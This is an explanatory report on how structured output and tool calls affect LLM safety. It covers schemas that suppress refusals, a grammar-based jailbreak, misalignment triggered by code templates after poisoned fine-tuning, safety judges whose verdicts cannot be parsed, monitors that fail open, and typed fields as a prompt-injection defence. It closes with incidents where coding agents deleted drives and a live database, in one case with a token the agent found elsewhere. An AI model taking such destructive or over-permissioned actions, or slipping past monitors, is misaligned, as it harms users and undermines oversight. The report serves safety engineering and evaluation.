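| Study | What the researchers compared | What prevents a conclusion about format |
|---|---|---|
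| Cartagena and Teixeira | Words and tool calls in the same run | Every run had tools |
| Nawal and colleagues | Words and tool calls in the same turn | The calls have no matching chat runs |
| Gupta and colleagues | Chat and tool versions of a request | The wording changed along with the tools |
| Lee, Sriram and Erichson | A model alone and inside a harness | Instructions, context, tools and the number of model calls all changed |

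Gupta and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their design. Their chat requests never mention tools, while the tool versions name specific ones, so a model might refuse the first wording and accept the second even if it had no tools. They did not test this by sending the tool wording to a model without tools.

Wording can make a difference of this size. When Nawal and colleagues kept the tool and the web address the same and replaced only the words for the harmful action with neutral ones, the rate of tool calls changed by an average of 19 points. Replacing the topic changed it by 8 points. But Cartagena and Teixeira found that naming a tool in the request, rather than describing only the goal, made a clear difference for just one of their six models, GPT-5.2. So the change of wording may explain part of the gap between chat and tools, but nobody knows how much.

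Nawal and colleagues also have evidence that models are less likely to call a tool when a request is harmful. Given the same address, their seven models fetched the page for 95% to 100% of requests to summarize it, but for only 8% to 90% of the harmful requests. Three closed models fetched it for 93% to 99% of the harmless requests and 21% to 44% of the harmful ones. A good part of what these models had learned about harmful requests therefore affected their tool calls.

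### Schemas with no way to decline or ask

A schema can rule out an honest answer even when the request is harmless. This happens when the schema enforces a required field and the model lacks the information to fill it, as with Dana's missing address. Providers' technical limits encourage developers to use required fields. Besides capping optional fields, Anthropic allows at most 16 fields that accept more than one type, including those that accept text or null. When a schema is too complex, it advises developers to make fields required where possible. It suggests this for fields with a reasonable default, but a developer who applies the advice more widely will prevent the model from leaving those fields blank.

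Closed lists of values cause a similar problem. Suppose a shop uses a model to sort customer messages into "billing", "delivery" and "returns", and a customer writes that a charger caught fire. Without a mask, the model might assign 80% probability to "safety", 15% to "returns" and 5% to "delivery". With the mask, "returns" rises to 75% and "delivery" to 25%. Either way, the shop's software receives a normal ticket, and nobody learns about the fire until someone reads the message. Adding "other" to the list would give the model a category for such messages.

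Developers can also force the model to call a particular tool. The model then can't ask a question, explain a problem or decide that no call is needed. If a user writes "set something up with Dana" and the developer has forced a call to `create_event`, the model has to choose a date and duration that the user never mentioned. A developer who wants a tool call every time could instead offer a second tool for asking the user a question, and let the model choose between them.

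Models tend to guess even without this pressure. The study mentioned earlier, in which models invented missing values, used a 2024 benchmark called NoisyToolBench. According to Albayaydh and colleagues, its researchers attribute the guessing to models' training to predict the next token. Current models may ask for missing values more often.

Developers have run into this in practice. In *Structured output generating meaningless data*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user had received filler values, and another developer pointed out that the model had been given no data to extract. That developer recommended allowing a second form of answer, labeled something like "insufficient_info", so that the program could distinguish missing information from a real result. In another thread, *Instruct refusal when using Model response format*, a user asks for a way to let the model decline when,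 for example, an image contains nothing to extract, and notes that OpenAI's refusal signal covers only unsafe requests.

Giving a model permission to abstain can help a great deal, as it did in the tests of silent service failures described earlier. In a schema, this means letting a field be null or adding an extra option to the field's list of allowed values, and telling the model when to use it.

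The same problem is more serious when requests are harmful. In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, Zhang, Lu and Li (2026) found that enforcing a grammar can suppress a model's refusals.

### Separate signals for refusals

The main providers try to avoid this conflict by reporting refusals outside the schema. When OpenAI introduced schema enforcement in August 2024, it added a separate refusal field to its responses. If the model declines an unsafe request, the explanation goes in that field, and the program should not expect a record. The calendar example in OpenAI's guide checks for a refusal before using the event. Anthropic lets a refusal override the schema and gives "refusal" as the reason the response stopped.

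Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes three ways in which a request can fail:

- A safety classifier, which is a separate program that watches for policy violations, stops the response. The response carries the refusal signal.
- The input fails a check before the model runs. The service returns an error.
- The model itself declines. The refusal arrives as ordinary text.

A refusal written inside a text field is the hardest of these for a program to detect, because the record could still fit the schema. The program might then add an event titled "I can't help with this" to the calendar without detecting an error.

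A harness can also mishandle a refusal that carries the proper signal. Anthropic warns that monitoring based only on error rates will miss refusals, since each one arrives as a successful response. In a batch job, the service lists a refused request as "succeeded". A company that processes 10,000 documents overnight and counts only errors could therefore see no errors even though some records are missing. Retrying a refused request on the same model usually produces another refusal.

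Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a classifier can stop a response partway through, and tells developers to discard any partial output. By then, a harness that runs each tool call as soon as it is complete might already have run one. Developers can also have the service pass refused requests to another model automatically. The response names the model that answered, but if the program doesn't record this, the developer may not notice that some results came from a model they never tested.

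Software between the provider and the developer can also hide the refusal signal. *Add refusal*, a change by a developer using the name qhenkart, added OpenAI's refusal field to a client library on 11 September 2024, five weeks after OpenAI introduced the field. Conversely, AI SDK's *Object generation failed with OpenAI* describes an error in which an unsupported schema produces the message "content-filter", which a developer could easily mistake for a safety refusal.

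A schema can cause a refusal. Anthropic warns that a field asking for the model's step-by-step reasoning may lead its classifier to stop the response, because the company restricts attempts to extract the reasoning that a model normally keeps in a separate block. Developers commonly put a reasoning field before the answer to protect accuracy, so they may see more refusals of harmless requests. Anthropic recommends asking for a short explanation instead, or using thinking mode.

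### Templates that bring out misaligned answers

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of a format changing how a model behaves. It studies emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad example starts to behave badly in general. In earlier work, models fine-tuned to write insecure code without warning the user also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

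Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the mixture. They then asked each model eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly, 100 times each. In one set of runs there was no system prompt. In the other, a system prompt asked the model to fill in a code template and write its answer as a Python string. The questions had nothing to do with programming in either case. These are the shares of misaligned answers:

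| Condition | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No template, up to 90% insecure code in training | Below 0.4% | Below 2.1% |
| Template, 20% insecure code | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| Template, 90% insecure code | 25.0% | 43.3% |

A developer who tested these models only in chat would have found almost nothing wrong. Models trained on a mixture with just 5% insecure code still gave some misaligned answers with the template. Even after further training on 10,000 harmless conversations, models that looked fine on the standard questions could still give misaligned answers to prompts that resembled code.

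The template probably has this effect because it resembles the bad training examples. The researchers got a similar result without changing the format. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes in which the fish dishes, 20% of the total, contained poison. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. Format is therefore one of many cues that can trigger behaviour a model learned from bad data.

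The result has limited implications for structured output. The models had gone through deliberately harmful training, in a setup the researchers call small-scale and artificial. The prompt asked for the template, but no mask enforced it, and the experiment did not test JSON or tool calls. It gives no reason to think that asking an ordinary model for JSON makes it misaligned. The practical risk is for developers who fine-tune their own models. If the flawed examples in a company's training data are all in the format its software uses, the model might pass a safety test in chat and misbehave only in that format.

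### An experiment that would isolate the format

To measure how enforcement itself affects refusals, researchers would need to send the same requests to the same model, with the same tools and system prompt, and change only whether the mask is on. They would have to run an open model on their own servers. Anthropic adds format instructions to the prompt when a developer turns on structured outputs, so a comparison on its service would change two things at once.

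If the model can answer in words and the mask applies only after it has begun a tool call, the mask can't change how often it begins one, so the refusal rate should be the same in both conditions, apart from chance variation. A clear difference would suggest a fault in the decoding engine or an unnoticed change in the prompt, either of which might also explain the odd calendar results in Ray's study.

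If the mask covers the whole response, the result depends on whether the schema lets the model decline. The researchers could compare two schemas that differ only in whether they include an option to decline, and count how often the model uses it. They would also need matched harmless requests, since a model that declines everything would otherwise look safe. To detect a change in the refusal rate from 50% to 55%, they would need about 1,600 independent runs in each condition. This is affordable, as Cartagena and Teixeira spent about $120 on all their runs.

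Studies should also record the actions a model attempts separately from those the software carries out. Without a mask to enforce the output format, some harmful calls will be malformed and fail, and a study that counts only completed actions will score those failures as safe. With the mask on, the same calls would succeed, so the number of completed harmful actions could rise even if the model attempted no more of them. Lee, Sriram and Erichson make a similar point about their chemistry agents, whose responses may fail for technical reasons even when they aren't refusals. They expect such errors to offer less protection as models improve.

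## What validators, monitors and evaluations do with output they cannot parse

A malformed harmful call usually fails, but only because some program rejects it. Most systems put several checks between what a model writes and what the software does. Some of those checks are language models, and their verdicts are structured output that can fail in the ways already described. When the harness can't parse a safety check's verdict, it must either allow the action or block it. Researchers testing models face a similar choice when they score an answer they can't parse.

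### The checks between output and action

Suppose a call from the calendar assistant has to pass five checks before an invitation goes out:

| Check | What it catches | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | Truncated JSON, text around the JSON | Any valid JSON, even with fields missing |
| Schema check | A missing attendee, "thirty" as a duration, an unknown tool | A wrong date in the right format, an invented address |
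| Content rules | A duration of 3,000 minutes, a date in the past | A meeting booked one week late |
| Permission check | An invitation to an outsider, if the user may not send those | Any mistaken invitation that the user may send |
| Human approval | A wrong date, if the person knows the right one | Errors the person overlooks or cannot judge from the call |

The first two checks use only the text and the schema, while the later ones require more information about the situation. None of them runs if the model makes no call. Human approval is the only check likely to catch a plausible but wrong date, but a person can hardly approve hundreds of calls for a single message.

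Content rules can cover much more than limits on numbers. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MANTRA*, had GPT-5.4 turn written procedures, including a purchasing manual and a guide to airline cabin safety, into rules that a program can check against an agent's tool calls. One rule forbids a purchase order for a monitor that is already in stock, even though such an order could fit the schema. Six models attempted 285 tasks five times each. Of the 10,895 failed checks, 20% involved a forbidden call, and 76% involved a required call that was missing or had the wrong arguments, often a lookup such as checking the inventory. A harness could prevent some of these failures by refusing a purchase order until the agent has checked the stock.

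Rules about free text are much harder to write. Under the cabin-safety guide, crews must not tell passengers about a bomb threat, but the announcement tool accepts any text. A rule against all announcements would block harmless ones, and a rule against one exact sentence would miss other wordings. The generated rules also contained mistakes. Some required "New York" in a flight booking where the tool expected an airport code such as JFK, so they would have rejected correct calls. Of the 703 test cases that GPT-5.4 generated, 285 passed automatic validation and the researchers' review.

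A permission check doesn't need to interpret the user's intention. In one of Cartagena and Teixeira's settings, for example, the harness blocked forbidden calls regardless of what the model had written to the user.

### Verdicts that a program cannot read

Where a rule can't capture what matters, as with the announcements, developers often use another model as a judge. *Diagnosing with Insights* includes a typical prompt, in which the judge must decide whether an agent's action matches the purpose of the previous step and respond only in valid JSON with a true-or-false field. The software then uses that field as the verdict.

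Some LLM judges often fail to return a readable verdict. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), about 24% of one judge's verdicts were unreadable, compared with almost none of another's. The first judge wrote its reasoning before its verdict, and its long responses hit a limit of 4,096 tokens before they reached the verdict. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested whether judges change their verdicts when researchers reword the safety policy. Three of the four judges always returned readable JSON. The fourth, Gemini-Flash, returned malformed JSON in 153 of 735 comparisons, and the researchers had already dropped 55 of 300 items because of other unreadable output.

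Misread verdicts are more dangerous than unreadable ones because they raise no error. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) used a program that searched each response for the word "CORRECT". Because "INCORRECT" contains that word, the program counted every negative verdict as positive, just as a search for "SAFE" would match "UNSAFE". The researchers found the bug only because the totals contradicted transcripts they had read themselves.

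*Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) describes a similar error with a guard, a model that decides whether to block content. The researchers read its verdict from the probabilities it gave to the "safe" and "unsafe" labels. They first read these probabilities at the start of the response, but this guard writes two line breaks before its verdict, so the measured block rate was zero, although the guard blocks almost everything. They now also record the total probability of the two labels at the position they read. If this total is far from 1, they treat the result as a format failure.

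A more forgiving parser can reduce the number of unreadable verdicts. *Context Over Content* (2026) searches for "UNSAFE" before "SAFE", then for common phrases and numerical scores, and finally asks a second model to interpret the response. This produced a verdict for all 18,240 judgments. But a forgiving parser can also produce wrong verdicts. As a last resort, *SLMJury* (2026) takes whichever of "correct" and "incorrect" appears last in the text, which could turn "I cannot say that this is correct" into approval.

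*Pinned and Still Unstable* recommends enforcing a schema that puts the reasoning before the verdict. Its researchers also abandon a re-run if more than 1% of the verdicts in that run are unreadable. As with other closed lists of values, "safe" and "unsafe" should not be the only choices. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents, gives its judge a third label, "ambiguous", for cases with too little evidence.

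### Failing open and failing closed

A system fails open if it lets an action proceed when a check gives no usable verdict, and fails closed if it blocks the action. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a system that fails closed. A classifier checks the prompts that programmers send to coding agents for confidential data, and the system blocks a prompt if the classifier takes longer than ten seconds, can't be reached, returns invalid JSON or gives a decision the software doesn't recognize. *PolicyGuard* justifies this on the grounds that leaked data cannot be recovered, while a false alarm only inconveniences a programmer.

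Other systems fail open to keep the service running. OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its Guardrails library explains that if a check fails to execute, the request continues by default and the library reports that the check was not triggered. It calls this "Fail-Safe Mode" and gives an invalid model name as an example of such a failure. A typo in a configuration file could therefore disable a check for every request. Developers can turn on a stricter mode that raises an error instead.

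Microsoft's *Content filtering* documented similar behaviour for Azure OpenAI in October 2024. If the filter was down or too slow, the request completed without filtering and returned a success status code, with an error message in a separate field. A program that didn't read that field would treat the text as if it had passed the filter.

An example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of the harmful actions it judges. For simplicity, assume it never flags a harmless action. If every verdict is readable, five harmful actions get through.

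Now let u be the share of verdicts on harmful actions that the harness can't read. If the system fails open, all of those actions get through, along with 5% of the rest:

harmful actions that pass = 100 × (u + 0.05 × (1 − u))

With 2% unreadable, this gives 2 + 4.9 = 6.9. With 20%, it gives 20 + 4 = 24. If the system fails closed, only the 5% that the classifier misjudges get through, but the system also blocks every harmless action with an unreadable verdict:

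| Unreadable verdicts | Harmful actions that pass, failing open | Harmful actions that pass, failing closed | Harmless actions blocked, failing closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2% of all verdicts | 6.9 | 4.9 | 198 |
| 20% on harmful actions, 2% on harmless ones | 24 | 4 | 198 |

A developer could easily miss the difference between the last two rows. Harmful actions are so rare that the overall share of unreadable verdicts rises only from 2.0% to 2.2%, while the number of harmful actions that get through more than triples. To notice the problem, the developer would have to measure the share of unreadable verdicts separately on actions known to be harmful.

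Verdicts on harmful actions may be unreadable more often than other verdicts, because a judge may refuse to discuss harmful content and an attacker could try to provoke a very long response or one that breaks the format. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for model judges, records refusals separately from malformed verdicts, partly because rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can affect whether a judge gives a verdict at all.

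Whether to fail open or closed depends on how bad it is to allow a harmful action compared with blocking a harmless one. In the second row, failing closed stops two more harmful actions and blocks 198 harmless ones, so it is worthwhile if allowing a harmful action is more than 99 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. In the third row, that threshold falls to about 10 times. Failing closed can also do harm, for example if the blocked action is an urgent warning.

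Retrying the judge first reduces the number of actions the choice affects. If failures are independent, one retry cuts the share of unreadable outputs from 2% to 0.04%, or four actions in 10,000, which a person could review.

### How evaluations score missing answers

An unreadable answer in a safety test may come from a refusal, a format error or a misunderstanding of the task. A scoring program often can't distinguish these causes, and its rule for scoring unreadable answers can completely change the test result.

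*MANAGERBENCH* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models will harm people to reach a business goal. In one scenario, a farm can harvest faster by reducing the safety distance between machines and workers. In a second set of scenarios, the only harm is to objects such as furniture, and the right choice is to pursue the goal. The model has to write "My answer is" followed by A or B. The paper counts any other response as wrong in both sets, on the grounds that a safe option was always available.

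Seven of the eight configurations gave no answer in 0.2% to 4.7% of cases, but Gemini-2.5-Pro with limited thinking gave none in 44.5%. Few of these failures look like refusals, since a search of its responses for phrases such as "cannot choose" found no matches. Simhi and colleagues attribute the failures to the limited thinking, but truncation may also have contributed. This configuration had a limit of 1,024 tokens, and its published example puts the answer at the end of a long analysis.

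The scoring rule determines how safe this configuration looks. The table below shows its score for avoiding harm to people under four rules, assuming that missing answers were equally common in both sets:

| Treatment of missing answers | Score for avoiding harm |
|---|---|
| Count them as wrong, as the benchmark does | 34% |
| Replace each with a random choice | 57% |
| Leave them out | 62% |
| Count them as safe, since the model chose no harmful action | 79% |

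The same model without the thinking limit scored 56%. Simhi and colleagues suggest that more reasoning may help models with such dilemmas, although they advise caution with the limited configuration's results. The missing answers could explain the whole improvement. If they are excluded, the limited configuration scores higher than the unlimited one on both harm to people (62% against 56%) and harm to objects (87% against 85%). The questions it answered may have been easier, so this doesn't show that limiting its thinking made it safer.

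Other evaluations document different rules. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses two. For SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test, it follows an earlier protocol and replaces each unreadable answer with a random option. For BBQ, a test of social bias, it leaves out answers that reviewers could not interpret. *JMed48k* (2026), a set of questions from Japanese medical licensing exams, counts refusals, unreadable answers and missing outputs as wrong, so that a model can't raise its score by skipping hard questions. That rule makes sense for an exam, but in a safety test it can make a model that refuses or breaks the format look harmful.

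In tests of agents, doing nothing can also look like good behaviour. In Anand and colleagues' tests, 7.6% of runs by the open model GPT-OSS-20B produced no readable record of tool calls, and the rate was 23.4% on the purchasing and travel tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never had this problem, but in 21% of its failures on cabin safety it wrote text and called no tools. The researchers suspect that the unusually long manual made the model passive or led it to refuse. Their benchmark requires some calls and forbids others, so a run without calls fails, but the same run would get a perfect score on a benchmark that checked only for forbidden calls.

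*SABER* (2026), a test of coding agents, separates safe refusals from runs it labels "Incapable", which made up 12.5% of all runs. An agent gets no safety credit for refusing outright when it had a clear safe way to finish the task. This rule affected 233 of 9,308 runs. Counting those as safe refusals would lower the rate of harmful runs from 73.8% to 71.8% and leave the ranking of the 13 models almost unchanged. These figures imply that the rate excludes incapable runs, so the harmful share of all runs would be about 65%.

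*MemRiskBench* (2026) counts a refusal without a tool call as a failure by default, but a second version of the score counts it as a pass for two kinds of risk where refusing is the right response. The paper also reports that 20 of its test definitions expected a value with a label in front of it, which no model wrote in full. Removing the label from 19 of them changed 39 of 600 scores without any new model runs.

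Errors in scoring often make models look safer than they are. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) gives examples in which a model failed to understand audio or images and a judge rated its irrelevant answer as safe. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) lists the defects found in its own evaluation, six of which inflated apparent safety. Researchers have little reason to look for a bug when no attack appears to succeed.

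Counting only readable output can mislead as well. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) uses InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks on agents. InjecAgent reports the attack success rate among valid outputs. If half a model's outputs are valid and 20% of those carry out the attack, the reported rate is 20%, although only 10% of all attempts succeeded. The 20% figure may better predict what would happen after the developer fixes the format errors. InjecAgent also reports the share of outputs that are valid, so readers can calculate both rates.

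Some benchmarks score what the agent attempted. *LPS-Bench* (2026) counts an agent as unsafe if it follows an attacker's instructions, even if the tool then fails. Agent Security Bench counts a harmful call as a successful attack even if the agent also refuses. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) found refusals in 5% to 28% of the attacks that Agent Security Bench scored as successful, and reports a second success rate that excludes them. The rate that includes them is more useful when the call itself does the damage.

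Researchers can report a range when they can't tell what a missing verdict would have been. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* does this for Gemini-Flash by counting every unreadable comparison first as a stable verdict and then as a changed one. Because 153 of the 735 comparisons were unreadable, the range is about 21 percentage points wide.

### Typed fields as a defence

Structured output can also make an agent safer. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) compares this with SQL injection, in which text that an attacker types into a form becomes part of a database command. Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. A language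 model receives instructions and data as one stream of tokens, and training has not taught it to separate them reliably. The paper concludes that software outside the model has to enforce the separation.

Labelling untrusted text as data isn't a sufficient defence. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) tested putting such text inside a simulated tool result and found that developers can't currently rely on this.

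*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two agents. One reads the untrusted text but cannot take actions. It passes its findings to the other, which can act but never sees the text. Schema enforcement limits the findings to numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list.

One of their three test systems schedules meetings by email. The first agent reads the other person's replies and returns a list of time slots. The test calendars had about 60 one-hour slots a week, so each item in the list can only be one of those times. A reply that asks for the user's private calendar has no way to reach the second agent. A shopping agent turns each product review into two scores from 0 to 10, and a bug-fixing agent turns a bug report into a category, file numbers and line numbers. Jacob and colleagues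 compared each system with an ordinary agent:

| Agent | Successful attacks, ordinary | Successful attacks, typed fields | Tasks completed, ordinary | Tasks completed, typed fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 31.7% | 0% | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Calendar | 63.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Bug fixing | 98.9% | 0% | 68.3% | 45.0% |

The researchers used one fixed attack for each agent, but the protection doesn't depend on the attack's wording, because a number can't carry text. The shopping and calendar agents completed no fewer tasks with the defence in place. The bug-fixing agent succeeded about a third less often, probably because a written description of a bug contains information that a category and line numbers can't convey. Each system also needs at least two agents, and the schema for bug reports took considerable testing to design.

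Typed fields don't prevent false information. An attacker can still suggest a time nobody wants or write a fake review that earns a 10. The shopping agent takes the median of the scores, so a single fake review has little effect, but many could change the result.

Tasks that need free text are harder to protect. The calendar system lets the first agent write a meeting description, which the second agent copies into the calendar without reading it. An attacker's instructions could therefore end up in the calendar, where another agent might read them later.

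The protection also depends on the system failing closed. If the first agent's output doesn't parse and the harness passes on the raw text, the second agent receives the attacker's instructions too.

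## When a bad tool call causes real harm

Most bad tool calls do no lasting harm, because something stops them or somebody corrects the result. A bad call leads to a lasting loss only when all of these conditions hold:

- The harness executes the call.
- The tool has the authority to do damage.
- No later check stops the action.
- Nobody can undo the effect.

If the calendar assistant invites Dana for the wrong Thursday, the first three conditions hold but the fourth doesn't, because a second email can correct the mistake. If an agent deletes the only copy of a folder, all four hold. The fourth condition is a matter of degree, since a company that recovers its database after a day has still lost a day's business.

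These conditions depend mostly on the system around the model. Suppose a model writes a dangerous deletion command once in 100,000 calls. If a person catches 80% of those commands and backups cover 90% of the rest, one call in 5 million causes a permanent loss. Without human review or backups, one call in 100,000 does, 50 times as many. Leveson makes a similar point in *Safety-III* about a gun, which is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded mall but safe to fire only in the desert.

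### Four ways a command can be unsafe

Safety engineers use the word hazard for a state of the system that can lead to a loss. One of Leveson's examples is giving a patient the wrong medication, which does not always do harm but still has to be prevented. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method that Leveson developed, is a way of finding hazards before they cause losses. Engineers go through each command that a controller can give and ask how it could be unsafe. The method distinguishes four ways, and failures in structured output can cause all of them:

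| Unsafe control action | Output failures that can cause it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action missing | A truncated, rejected or dropped call, a refusal, or no call at all | The command to stop an infusion pump never reaches the pump |
| Action given when unsafe | A valid-but-wrong value, an invented value | A dose of 50 micrograms goes out as 50 milligrams |
| Wrong timing or order | Slow retries, repeated calls, a skipped step | An agent deletes the original files before it has copied them |
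| Wrong duration | A wrong number, a default that replaces a missing value | A 30-minute infusion runs for 300 minutes |

The medication order might look like this:

```json
{"name": "order_medication",
 "input": {"drug": "levothyroxine", "dose": 50, "unit": "mg"}}
```

A dose of 50 mg instead of 50 mcg is 1,000 times too high. If the schema allows both units, the call passes validation. A limit of 300 on the dose field would not help, because 50 is below it. To catch the error, the hospital's software would have to convert the dose to a single unit and compare it with a maximum for that drug.

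Rejecting a malformed call is safe only when doing nothing is safe, so with the stop command, the loud failure is the dangerous one. Suppose the pump delivers 100 ml an hour and the model's call lacks a closing brace. If the harness returns the error and the model corrects the call within 20 seconds, the patient receives about half a millilitre too much. If the harness drops the call and a nurse notices half an hour later, the patient receives 50 ml too much. In a command to start the pump, the same error would only have delayed treatment.

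### The Antigravity drive deletion

Antigravity is a Google program in which an AI agent writes and runs code. In November 2025 a photographer and graphic designer in Greece, whom the press calls Tassos M, was using it to build a tool for rating and sorting photos. He was not a professional developer. According to the AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D: Drive* (2026), the agent tried to clear the project's cache on 27 November and ran this command:

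```text
rmdir /s /q d:\
```

On Windows, `rmdir` removes a folder, `/s` includes everything inside it, and `/q` skips the confirmation prompt. The target was the root of the D: drive, which contains all the drive's files and folders. How-To Geek's *Google Antigravity IDE deleted someone's entire drive* (2025) reports that the intended target was a project folder such as `.vite`.

All four conditions held, at least for that drive. Tassos was running Antigravity in Turbo mode, which lets the agent execute commands without asking. The agent could delete files anywhere on the drive, and no check compared the target with the project folder. The command bypassed the Recycle Bin, and TechRadar's *Google's Antigravity AI deleted a developer's drive and then apologized* reports that recovery software could not retrieve his media files. But The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire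 drive out of existence* (2025) adds that he had already backed up most of the lost files to another drive.

Nobody has established why the command had that target. In a Hacker News discussion, one commenter guessed that a folder name contained a space and the agent left out the quotation marks, so Windows cut the path short. This explanation is popular, and the site frontpage copied it. Another commenter thought it had come from the agent's own explanation afterwards. A third tested an unquoted path beginning `Z:\ETSY 2025\`. Windows tried to delete `Z:\ETSY` and then reported that it could not find the other pieces, but it left the drive alone. Others suggested that the agent had worked its way up the path after each failed deletion, or had put a stray space after `D:\`. The commenters had no record of the deletion to test these ideas against. Google told The Register that it was investigating.

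A schema would almost certainly not have stopped the command. Google has not published the tool call, but a call to run a command usually looks something like this (JSON requires the backslash to be doubled):

```json
{"name": "run_command",
 "input": {"command": "rmdir /s /q d:\\"}}
```

The schema for such a tool requires only that the command be a string, so the destructive command and the correct one both pass validation, and constrained decoding would allow either. A developer could add a pattern that forbids `rmdir` on a drive root, but an agent can delete the same files with a different command or a short Python script.

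A different tool might have prevented the loss. If the agent had been given a `clear_folder` tool whose only argument was a choice between "cache" and "build", no valid call could have named the drive. Ordinary code would have turned that choice into a path. An agent limited to such tools could do much less, which is probably why most coding agents can run any command.

### Malformed commands inside valid tool calls

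Other cases from 2025 and 2026 have better evidence about what the agent ran:

| Case | Type | Best evidence of the cause | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, June 2026 | Malformed command | A logged command, and staff who recognized the fault | Windows reinstalled |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Valid but wrong | The hosting company's account | A 30-hour outage, then recovery |
| Codex, July 2026 | Valid but wrong | OpenAI's statement | Home folders deleted |
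| Gemini CLI, July 2025 | Other: a failed command taken for a success | The user's report and the agent's messages | All but one file overwritten |
| Claude Code, September 2026 | Other: links led to the real files | The user's report | 48,218 working files deleted |

Of the five cases, only the Cursor case involved malformed output from the agent, and even there the tool call itself was valid. Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. In *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, a user describes asking the agent on 15 June 2026 to move a folder from the desktop to another drive. The move worked, but the agent then tried to delete the empty original folder with a command that had one set of quotation marks inside another.

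Notebookcheck explains how this goes wrong in a similar case from February 2026, in which GPT-5.3 Codex wrote the command. With a simplified path, the steps are:

```text
Intended:  rmdir /s /q "C:\Users\me\Desktop\old"
Written:   cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"C:\Users\me\Desktop\old\""
Result:    rmdir /s /q \
```

The model put a backslash before each inner quotation mark to show that the mark was part of the text. PowerShell, the newer of the two Windows command programs, uses a different character for this, so it ended the quoted text at the first inner quotation mark. The older program, `cmd`, then received a lone backslash as the folder to delete, and it reads a lone backslash as the root of the current drive. The error messages in the Cursor user's log fit this explanation because they list files all over the drive, with paths that start with a backslash instead of a drive letter.

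The user estimates the loss at about 200 GB. That figure is uncertain because the user also reported that free space on the drive fell from 400 GB to 200 GB, whereas deleting files should increase free space. Cursor's staff replied that the description matched a known fault, but they did not say they had examined this user's records.

Automatic execution was on. The log shows that the user had approved a file deletion one step earlier, but it records no decision about the `rmdir` command. Cursor's staff acknowledged that their deletion protection mainly catches `rm`, the equivalent command on other systems. Asking for approval might not have helped much either. *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows* describes a case in which another user lost files on a D: drive. The staff agreed there that a person reviewing such a command would probably miss the problem,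 because the command looks correct until Windows interprets it.

An Antigravity user reported a similar loss in July 2026. In *CRITICAL BUG*, the agent gives its command as `rmdir /s /q \`, with the same bare backslash. The same quoting fault could explain the deletion of Tassos's drive, although the command reported in that case explicitly names `d:\`.

### Valid calls with the wrong target

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies and kept its database with the hosting company Railway. In April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. According to an online account by the founder, Jer Crane, quoted in PC Gamer, the agent found that some login details didn't match and tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found in an unrelated place. The volume contained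 the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

Railway published the request in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It was well formed, named an existing operation and carried a genuine token, so no parser or schema check had a reason to reject it. The other conditions for harm came from PocketOS's setup and Railway's product:

- **Authority.** The token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway offers narrower tokens, but Abdelwahab concedes that its website did not make the choice clear.
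- **Checks and undo.** A customer who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind. The same deletion through the programming interface took effect at once.
- **Backups.** The deletion also made the customer's backups appear unavailable, although Railway had other copies stored elsewhere.

Railway recovered the data and now delays all such deletions by 48 hours. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage. Railway's account is good evidence of what the request did, particularly since Railway admits weaknesses in its own product, but weaker evidence of why the agent sent it. In *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), Tom's Hardware reported finding no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

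A valid command can also be wrong because the agent lacks information. Fortune (2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, erased the live system of a developer named Grigorev while cleaning up duplicates. A setup mistake on his new laptop had left the software without correct information about which resources were real. Grigorev recovered his data with help from Amazon's support staff. He wrote that by letting the agent make and execute the changes, he had removed checks that should have prevented the deletion.

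The Codex deletions involved `$HOME`, a name that normally stands for the folder containing all of a user's files. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team at OpenAI, explained that GPT-5.6 sometimes tried to make `$HOME` stand for a temporary folder, then deleted the real one by mistake. The same command to delete `$HOME` removes the temporary folder if the change has taken effect and all of the user's files if it hasn't. Sottiaux said this happened most often when users gave Codex full access and turned off its sandbox, which limits what a program can reach.

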